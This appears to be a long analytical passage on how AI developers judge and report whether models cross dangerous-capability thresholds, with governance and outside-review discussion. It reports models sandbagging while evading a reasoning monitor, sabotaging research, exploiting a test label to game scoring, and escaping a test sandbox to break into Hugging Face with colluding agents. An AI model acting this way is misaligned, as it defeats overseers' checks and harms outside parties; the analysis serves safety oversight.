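| Which mutations would appear next in viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

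The rows use different scales, so they aren't comparable. The first and third tests measure how well the model's predictions match laboratory results. The second measures how much of the variation the model can explain. The last measures how surprising the real mutations were given the model's predictions, so a lower score is better on that test.

This meets several of Stein-Perlman's demands. Readers can see the marks, how far below them Astra fell, and some of the help it had, such as the 5,000 labelled examples, programming environment and web search on the virus shell test. On the other three tests, OpenAI also ran a version trained to be helpful without refusing, and the best scores in the table include that version's results.

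OpenAI also explains why some of the tests should be relevant to the threshold. It describes the human protein task as more constrained than designing something new and argues, as in a rule-out test, that a model that does badly on it may have limited Critical capability.

The marks are the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI says setting them was difficult and calls them preliminary. For the three new tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It reports no scores by human experts on any of the four tests, so readers can't tell whether a good biologist would score about 0.60 or far lower.

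On the virus shell test, a freely available protein model scored 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, about three-quarters of the way from that score to the mark the experts suggested. If they had suggested 0.5, Astra would have crossed it, and so would GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. OpenAI doesn't say how many scores above a mark it would have taken to change its conclusion.

The tests also cover only part of the definition. OpenAI names creative ideation and the design of new pathogens as important bottlenecks, but classifies all four tests as design. None of them tests whether a model could complete the full engineering cycle alone. SecureBio's outside tests of Astra come closer to measuring that. The helpful version of Astra reached 83 per cent of published performance when reproducing biological AI models from scientific papers by itself, up from 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both versions that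 SecureBio tested designed plausible proteins within its limits on time and computing power, which it had not seen any earlier model do. These results fall far short of making a weapon, but OpenAI refers only to the four tests in its stated reasoning and doesn't explain how it weighed SecureBio's results.

OpenAI is candid about two older tests that it retired. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. There was always exactly one, though the model did not know this. The mark was 30 per cent, and Astra scored zero. If a correct answer meant naming that one protein, picking one at random would have scored about 20 per cent. A score well below chance suggests that the model was approaching the task in the wrong way, perhaps by choosing several proteins each time, and is weak evidence of how much biology the model knows. OpenAI found that some earlier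 versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

Without this explanation, a zero against a mark of 30 would have looked like the strongest evidence in the report.

The biology section also shows how a raw score alone can understate a model's ability. For the lower High threshold, OpenAI set a mark of 80 per cent on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true figure may lie between the two, but a cautious developer has to use the higher one, and OpenAI treats Astra as High.

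### Astra and AI self-improvement

OpenAI gives much less support for its claim that Astra is below High for AI self-improvement. It used five tests, which covered debugging, writing efficient code for OpenAI's own hardware, training a small model, improving an existing model, and machine learning competitions. The card doesn't define High in its self-improvement section, and it mentions a mark for only one of the five tests.

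That test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, equivalent to solving 32 of them. OpenAI says this is below the threshold for High, but doesn't state the threshold in the text.

The missing threshold matters because the test included only 41 bugs. If they are typical of the bugs that OpenAI's researchers encounter, the 95 per cent interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 63 to 88 per cent. Astra would be well below a threshold of 95 per cent, but one more success would have taken it past a threshold of 80 per cent.

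OpenAI's other reason is that its tests are narrow. It says, for instance, that Astra's success in training a small model "does not demonstrate" the ability to run training at the frontier. That would be a good reply to a claim that Astra had reached the threshold, but it doesn't support OpenAI's claim that Astra has not reached it, because the test can't rule out the ability either.

The human comparisons are more useful than those in the Critical biology section. On the training task, the best human solution cuts the time needed by 72 per cent, so readers can compare a model's score with that figure. The time researchers spent provides a similar comparison for the debugging test. But OpenAI doesn't explain how far a model would have to exceed these human results before it significantly sped up research.

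OpenAI's conclusion may well have been correct. It placed a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High, so its evidence did eventually meet the threshold. Readers who knew which results would meet it could have seen the models getting closer.

OpenAI's sandbagging results also bear on these findings. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports this in the card's monitoring section. In the capability section, it repeats that test results are a lower bound but doesn't say how the possibility of sandbagging affected its conclusions on biology or self-improvement.

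### Google DeepMind, xAI and the overall picture

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro covers an earlier step, choosing which dangers to test for. The company says it looked for situations in which the model could give attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm, using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It acknowledges that its harm estimates are highly uncertain because there is little historical evidence, and it uses them mainly to decide which scenarios matter most. This helps readers see why a test was included, but to judge a finding they also need to know how a score on that test relates to the threshold.

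According to its website, Google DeepMind puts full results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards. It has revised its framework several times, most recently in April 2026, so readers need to know which version a finding refers to. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and for the approach to evaluating content safety. A developer that uses such a cross-reference for a capability finding has to confirm that the old tests are still hard enough for the new model.

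xAI, which makes the Grok models, has moved from publishing nothing on dangerous capabilities to publishing something. In early 2025 it had only promised to run such tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes assessments of weapons capability, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, with a description of the methods and results for each.

The table compares the four findings on Opus 5.5 and Astra. The Opus 5.5 columns cover Anthropic's executive summary and the Astra columns cover the capability section of OpenAI's card, so the columns differ in detail partly because these sources differ in length.

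| | Opus 5.5: novel weapons | Opus 5.5: AI research | Astra: Critical biology | Astra: self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Helping to make novel weapons | Replacing researchers, or a sustained doubling of pace due to AI | Helping an expert create a novel threat, or completing the full cycle alone | Named as High, not defined |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Overcoming certain weaknesses, with no score given | A doubling, but the measured pace is not given | A mark for each test, but no rule for combining them | A mark on one test of five, with no value in the text |
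| Elicitation | Not described | Not described | Tools on some tests, and a version without refusals on three | Time limits, hardware and tools for some tests |
| Human comparison | Experts, in words only | Anthropic's staff, in words only | None, though experts helped set most marks | Researchers' time on the bugs, and the best human training result |
| Reasoning | Similar to Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | Similar to Mythos 5.1, plus internal measures | All four scores fall short | One score falls short, and the tests are narrow |

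None of the four gives a complete argument. The two on Astra come from the same document, which suggests that OpenAI knows how to report a mark and a margin but did so for only one of them.

### A reporting standard, and how developers rate

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, is meant to make such omissions easier to spot. It focuses on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, what the model scored, how that score compares with those of people or other baselines, and how they interpreted the results.

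The last of these is the most important for a below-threshold finding. Under STREAM, a developer should connect its conclusion to the evidence and say what results would have changed that conclusion. Ideally, it would decide this before running the tests, because a company that sees the score first can find a reason why a slightly higher one would still have been safe.

OpenAI's Critical biology section would do fairly well against this list, though it lacks human scores and a rule for combining tests. The 2025 reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would do badly on interpretation. Meeting the standard would let other people see when a test was poor, but it would not make a finding correct, since a developer can report a poor test in full.

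Other ratings cover what developers promise. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how companies manage AI risk, scored twelve companies' safety policies for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). It used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

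The category closest to a below-threshold finding is risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds and justifying them. The median score in this category was 17 per cent. Even a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score only 39 per cent, the lowest such maximum of the four categories. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

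SaferAI judged whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. Some of the scoring was subjective, and the team acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company could write a vague policy and then publish an excellent capability report, or the reverse. But if its policy doesn't define how likely or how severe a harm has to be before it is unacceptable, the company has no precise threshold to compare the model against in its capability report.

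SaferAI also calculated that a company could score 54 per cent overall, three times the median, just by adopting practices its competitors already used. This counts against the idea that companies have left these practices out because nobody knows how to do them.

### What developers withhold, and why

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. OpenAI tested Astra's biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It showed the scenarios to selected outside experts but did not publish them, because they might help someone cause harm. It also withheld the names of software in which Astra had found flaws, since the owners might not have fixed the flaws yet.

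Publishing test questions can ruin a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. OpenAI kept its laboratory knowledge questions private for this reason, and used unpublished experimental data for its new Critical biology tests. In one public cyber test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead, so OpenAI thought Astra's perfect score on the test might be inflated.

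Companies may also have commercial reasons. Anthropic's measured pace of research would interest its competitors, and so would many of OpenAI's internal bugs.

These reasons justify withholding questions, pathogens, unpatched flaws and perhaps some internal data. They don't explain why OpenAI left out the mark on its debugging test, since a number such as 85 per cent would not reveal a bug or help anyone build a weapon. They also don't explain why a developer would leave out how many tests a model has to pass before the conclusion changes, how many attempts it had, or how human experts scored.

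A model could learn the marks in training and aim just below them, but only if it was already sandbagging. OpenAI publishes the marks for all eight of its current biology tests, so it evidently doesn't consider this risk a decisive reason to withhold them.

The figure for Anthropic's pace of research is a harder case because it is both sensitive and central to the finding. The company could publish a range, such as "between 1.2 and 1.5", and list the factors it allowed for. It could also let an outside reviewer see the exact figure and report whether it supports the conclusion. OpenAI already does something similar with its biological scenarios.

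## When do developers say they can no longer rule a capability out?

When a developer's tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can apply the stronger safeguards without proving that it has. The developer then doesn't have to defend a confident claim that the model is below the threshold, which is rarely done well in capability reports. Mistakes also do less harm, because if the model is weaker than the developer feared, the company has spent money on protections it didn't need and inconvenienced some customers.

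### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had found the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below its biological threshold, but expected a successor to come close. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company prepared early because it wanted the protections ready before a model required them and expected to need practice in running them.

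Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It said that determining this takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that it might return to the baseline protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

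Anthropic's policy favoured this choice because, as the company described it, a model counted as having crossed the threshold if it was unclear whether it had. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2 because Anthropic judged that its improvements did not bring it near the threshold.

The new protections included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of biological content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions by mistake. Anthropic also decides what its precautions have to achieve. In the same month, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, according to Anthropic (2026).

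OpenAI made a similar finding in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. In the agent's system card, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 and its Codex programming models as High in biology too.

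### Two Codex models, seven weeks apart

In November 2025, OpenAI found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected models to cross it "in the near future". It repeated that warning on 18 December, when it found GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold as well. Seven weeks later, on 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

OpenAI used the same reasoning for both models. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and described excelling on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

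These tests can rule a capability out only if the list of skills is right, and OpenAI could not have used them alone to show that a model had reached the threshold.

The table gives the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In the Cyber Range, a model attacks a simulated network, and OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
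|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Discovering exploits | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, all 15 scenarios | Complete attacks | 8 passed (53%) | 12 passed (80%) |
| Cyber Range, the 11 scenarios also used in December | Complete attacks | 8 passed | 10 passed |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, which CVE-Bench was meant to measure. If the company used the same pass mark in December and February, that mark was above 87 per cent and no higher than 90. OpenAI gave each model three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap between them was about three successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts were independent, chance alone could move that gap by nearly 9 points in either direction, so the older model might have passed on a second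 run.

The Cyber Range results support the December finding better. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four scenarios OpenAI had added since, and one of its eight passes came through a route OpenAI hadn't intended. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of the four new scenarios, one of them by working out how to attack a modified program without the hints earlier models had needed.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86 per cent against 68), about the same on evading defences and slightly worse on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Neither model solved any challenge in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison is only rough.

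The February results suggest that GPT-5.2-Codex was close to the threshold on at least one test, though they don't show that the December finding was wrong. Under a rule like Anthropic's, which required a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, OpenAI might have had to apply the stronger safeguards seven weeks earlier.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

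OpenAI still had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was below other thresholds. It ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defined as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. Yet Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model sometimes sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. Apollo also found that the model had become better at sabotaging AI research, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to cause harm.

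The other disputed negative finding was about autonomy. Safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework requires at High. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, according to Nolan (2026), in Fortune. But OpenAI had written in the system card that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", though an improvement doesn't prove that the model had enough autonomy to require the safeguards. OpenAI acted on hacking because it could not rule the capability out, yet it wanted autonomy to be demonstrated before it would act.

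### Astra between August and September

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had concluded this the night before from expert assessments and several days of internal tests, and it published no scores.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and described its evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

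There was more public evidence, and it was of a different kind. A model that scores high on known flaws may still be unable to find unknown ones, but breaking into a hardened browser through a new flaw is an example of what the threshold describes. It is less clear how much OpenAI itself learned in those 25 days. The August finding already rested partly on expert assessments that OpenAI did not describe, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested the same version of Astra both times.

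A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions for Critical, but the published September evidence doesn't clearly show that Astra met either. The first condition requires exploits of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI described expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system, and it paraphrased the requirement for no human intervention as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser. The second condition requires a model to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. The browser attack may have qualified, but OpenAI doesn't say how much direction the experts gave. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. If it was too quick to call Astra Critical, the mistake led to stronger safeguards.

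The precaution slowed OpenAI's work and required extra computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two announcements, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful attempts) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI linked the slowdown to Astra and the Hugging Face breach. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

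A Critical finding can halt a model's development. By the time OpenAI formally made that finding for Astra, it considered the model's safeguards sufficient for release and had restarted its largest paused training run four days earlier. It had done much of the work while Astra's status was undecided, when any work that met the new controls could continue. This was a sensible use of the "cannot rule out" finding, but it meant that little was left to halt under the framework's strictest duty.

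### The Hugging Face breach as evidence about ratings

A new model's success is weak evidence about whether its predecessor was below a threshold. Better evidence comes from retesting the earlier model with better tools, or from seeing it do something outside testing that its tests had suggested it couldn't.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI identified two models that took part. The main one was an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and in one case an agent running on it reproduced an attack that another agent had already developed. Astra was not involved, but another model in its family regained administrator access to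 an OpenAI system on 19 July, using material left behind by the earlier activity.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, which is below Critical, in a system card dated 9 July. OpenAI's description of the research model in the technical report doesn't include a rating. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not rated the research model Critical.

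Several critics thought that at least the research model met the Critical criteria. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" a model that did. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed, based on a plain reading of the framework, but noted that the phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than the agents had exploited. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and referred to its continuing review.

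The critics have a reasonable case about the research model. Its agents found and exploited unknown flaws, combined them and attacked another company over several days without human direction. But they also relied on passwords and access keys that people had accidentally made public, and their targets may not all have been hardened. The agents shared tools and stolen credentials on an improvised message board, so together they may have managed an attack that none could have completed alone. Testing one agent at a time could miss that. The case for re-rating GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker because it did less.

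When OpenAI first disclosed the breach, it promised to take its review to the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. The technical report that followed in August has sections on the intrusion, the response, the lessons for security and alignment, and the planned changes, but none on the models' ratings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) addressed how the agents behaved. In its 7 August announcement, after the breach, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical. None of this shows that either model was rated wrongly, and Calvin's question remains open.

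Whether the research model was Critical matters because the harm happened before release, when the framework requires much more of a Critical model than of a High one. At that stage, a High model needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour only for large-scale internal use. OpenAI reports that only a small number of staff used the research model, so if it was below Critical, the framework may have required few of the protections that would have helped.

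Incidents can also supply evidence that a test does not. Agents in a cyber test found and exploited a new flaw in one of OpenAI's internal software tools, and at least one of those agents ran on the research model. OpenAI had told the tool's maker about the flaw by 6 July. Its security staff handled the incident as a security problem, but it was also evidence of what the model could do. A developer could require its staff to pass such reports to whoever decides the rating.

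### How likely does a crossing have to be?

A developer can't wait for certainty about whether a model is above the danger threshold, so "cannot rule out" has to mean that the chance it is above the threshold is greater than some cutoff. Suppose the safeguards cost *C* and would prevent expected harm of *L* if the model is above the threshold. Applying them is worthwhile when the chance that it is above the threshold, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*.

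If the harm prevented would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, the cutoff is 1 per cent. In the earlier illustration, a model that failed the best of the three tests still had a 2.6 per cent chance of being above the threshold, so the developer should apply the safeguards. If the harm were only 20 times the cost, the cutoff would rise to 5 per cent and the developer could go without them after the same test result. A real developer would struggle to estimate *L*, but it makes some judgement about it whenever it decides whether to apply safeguards.

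Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a probability cutoff when announcing these findings, so readers can't tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a 3 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance. They also can't tell whether an earlier model that the company had judged to be below the threshold was nearly as likely to have the capability.

This leaves the developer free to choose when to declare that it can't rule a threshold out. A company may have to delay a product if it does this before its safeguards are ready, but loses little if they are already in place. OpenAI said its February cyber safeguards took months of work, so it was building them while it still reported its models as below High. The framework calls for this early preparation, and there is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the finding until its safeguards were ready. But outsiders would have less reason to wonder whether it did if OpenAI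 had published the cutoff in advance.

A developer that treats a model as having reached one threshold as a precaution must also rule out the next threshold with confidence. Once Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as ASL-3, its policy required it to determine that the model did not need ASL-4, and it did so. After OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, it had to conclude that the model was below Critical. A mistake at the higher level could be much worse. This requirement ends only at the highest threshold. OpenAI has no cyber threshold above Critical, so for Astra it has no further cyber capability to rule out and must rely on its safeguards.

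### Anthropic's move away from sharp thresholds

Anthropic took a different approach for AI research. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold at which its policy then required a full argument about the risks from a misaligned model. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

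This is a useful compromise. Anthropic kept its negative finding but examined the danger anyway, so even if the finding was wrong, someone had looked into the danger. It could tell that a report was due just by comparing the new model with an old one, which is usually easier than showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, under which it publishes regular Risk Reports on all its released models. It stopped using the AI Safety Levels as the main way to decide what each model needs, and now aims to give a strong argument that the risks are under control. It also withdrew its commitment to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up "less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra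 model citing cyber capabilities*).

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed reply to the change, thezvi argues that the old levels were valuable because they constrained Anthropic, forcing it either to do something expensive or to admit that it had not. He says a company that only has to convince itself can always produce an argument when a release matters enough, and that under Anthropic's new standard, "They decide what is a good argument." He also objects that the policy sets no condition a model must meet before release, though he accepts that a report may be more candid because it can't block a release.

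His review also says that Anthropic made its remaining findings easier in two ways. For autonomy, it stopped checking for a threshold and now assumes, as a precaution, that its models have the capability. For AI research, it adopted a much more demanding threshold, which is easier to rule out: that AI could compress two years of progress into one. thezvi wanted another threshold between the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 and this one.

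thezvi's criticism applies to sharp thresholds too, though less strongly. Anthropic also judged for itself whether Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, and by its own account that judgement was subjective. But a fixed threshold at least gives critics something definite to hold the company to, as Calvin and Johnson showed when they compared the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's definition of Critical.

The two companies' approaches led to different positions in August. OpenAI slowed its work after finding that it could not rule out a Critical capability level for Astra. The week OpenAI described its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

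OpenAI has also begun to use a trigger that doesn't depend on a danger threshold. After the breach, it required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model of "Sol capability or higher". Its staff can apply that rule without deciding whether a model is High or Critical, but they have to recognise when a new model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They could still miss a model that underperforms in tests.

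## Who checks the finding, inside and outside the company?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on a below-threshold finding, though at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve it. Colleagues can challenge the finding first, and a board can review it. The table shows who does what under OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

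| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing up the evidence | Staff compile a Capabilities Report on the model | In-house experts draft a Risk Report, which covers all released models |
| Challenging it | The Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper tests or outside opinions | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders |
| Deciding | The chief executive or someone they designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
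| Oversight | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the staff's feedback after approval |

The Safety Advisory Group is the main check at OpenAI, but its members depend on the leaders they advise for their positions. The chief executive, or the person they designate, appoints the members and chair. Members serve for a year, and the same leadership decides whether to reappoint them.

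The board is less dependent on the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand any report it needs. But OpenAI doesn't promise that the committee will read every Capabilities Report, so the committee may not review a finding unless it has some reason to suspect a problem. An employee could provide that reason, because staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

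OpenAI involves outside testers if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, for example because of the results in its Capabilities Report, and if suitable testers are available. Low scores on OpenAI's own automated tests therefore make an outside test less likely. This is a weakness because a model can also score low when OpenAI's testers have failed to draw out its full abilities, a problem that outside testers might have noticed.

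OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, requires it to record why it accepts the remaining risk from a model the framework covers. The record must also include the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold, and it is required whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. Outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI can complete the record alone.

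### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, when its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds and much of the text dated from 2023. The company had apparently not published the new version by mid-November. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes how it contains, tests and monitors its models from training to release.

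The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But it was still applying the old version when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, so the advisory group and the board handled the company's most serious rating under that version.

### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that says whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds in its policy. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. If Anthropic finds its model below a threshold, it has little need for that argument, because it can say the model isn't dangerous enough to matter. Anthropic then only has to inform the board and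 the trust.

The policy requires an outside review when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted in its public version that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are that extensive.

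| Anthropic's conclusion on automated AI research | Readers can judge the public report | The public report leaves out important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | No outside review required | Outside review required |
| Threshold not crossed | No outside review required | No outside review required |

The left-hand column is reasonable, because anyone can review a report that contains the important evidence. The problem is in the bottom-right cell, where Anthropic has concluded that its models are below the threshold, the public can't check that conclusion, and nobody outside the company is required to check it for them. If the conclusion is wrong, it also removes the requirement for a review that might have caught the mistake.

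Anthropic has some grounds for starting with a narrow requirement. It notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review, and it calls its own approach an experiment. It also says it will work towards seeking public outside review of its Risk Reports more generally. But the requirement covers only AI research, so a finding on novel biological weapons cannot trigger a compulsory review by itself, whether Anthropic concludes that a model is above or below that threshold.

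The finding on AI research also determines whether two promises to delay apply. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and hold back development until it can. If competitors with such models can all make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match their protections or delay development. Neither promise applies while Anthropic concludes that it has no such model and isn't about to develop one.

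Anthropic also defines the thresholds it is checked against. It revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed a capability threshold. In July, it clarified that it would not count the research threshold as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up its work but overall progress was steady or slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI doubled it, the pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not be crossed.

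Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend suggests that this has not begun. That is a fair reading of the danger. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve findings under the policy and also propose changes to it. The board must approve those changes after consulting the trust.

### Checks that don't depend on the threshold

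The trust is the strongest check on Anthropic's findings. Since April, it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not Anthropic thinks a threshold has been crossed. It also has to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic requires those reviewers to understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. They receive a report redacted only where legally necessary, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

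The timing of the review is weaker, because reviewers get the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic then asks for their comments within 30 days. A reviewer could expose a mistaken finding, but the company might already have acted on it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

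Inside Anthropic, at least 200 employees must receive the full report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. Some of these readers will know far more than an outsider about how the tests went, but they would be criticising their own employer.

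About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to check whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the organisation could confirm that the right people had approved a below-threshold finding without checking whether the finding was correct.

### Who decides that a model is "significantly more capable"?

Risk Reports can be six months apart, and Anthropic may release several models in between. It must publish an analysis of a new model if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. Version 2.2 of the policy set numerical thresholds for a similar decision, but version 3.4 gives none.

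A series of modest releases could avoid the requirement. If each of three new models were 20 per cent more capable than the last, the third would be 73 per cent more capable than the model that preceded all three, yet Anthropic might not consider any single step significant. The baseline for comparison can also rise with each release, because an analysis in a system card counts as public.

The next Risk Report must cover every released model, so a wrong judgement by Anthropic does limited damage and mainly affects how soon the fuller analysis appears. The judgement matters more for models that Anthropic uses only internally, because a Risk Report covers them only if the company determines that they pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts as posing such risks.

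### What outside reviewers have examined

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has done much of the outside work on these findings. It runs on donations and takes no payment from the developers, though they give it free access to their models. Twelve of the 15 evaluations METR lists were partnerships with a developer. METR did the other three, of DeepSeek or Qwen models, without the companies' involvement. The list includes no Gemini model.

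METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published the day the model was released in August 2025, examined whether poor results could be trusted. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. It found many cases of cheating but concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

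The checklist fills a gap in an outside test with little effort, because some of what testers need to know is in the developer's records. METR still had to rely on OpenAI's answers. But a company that gives specific written assurances has more to lose if one is false than a company that only hands over a model.

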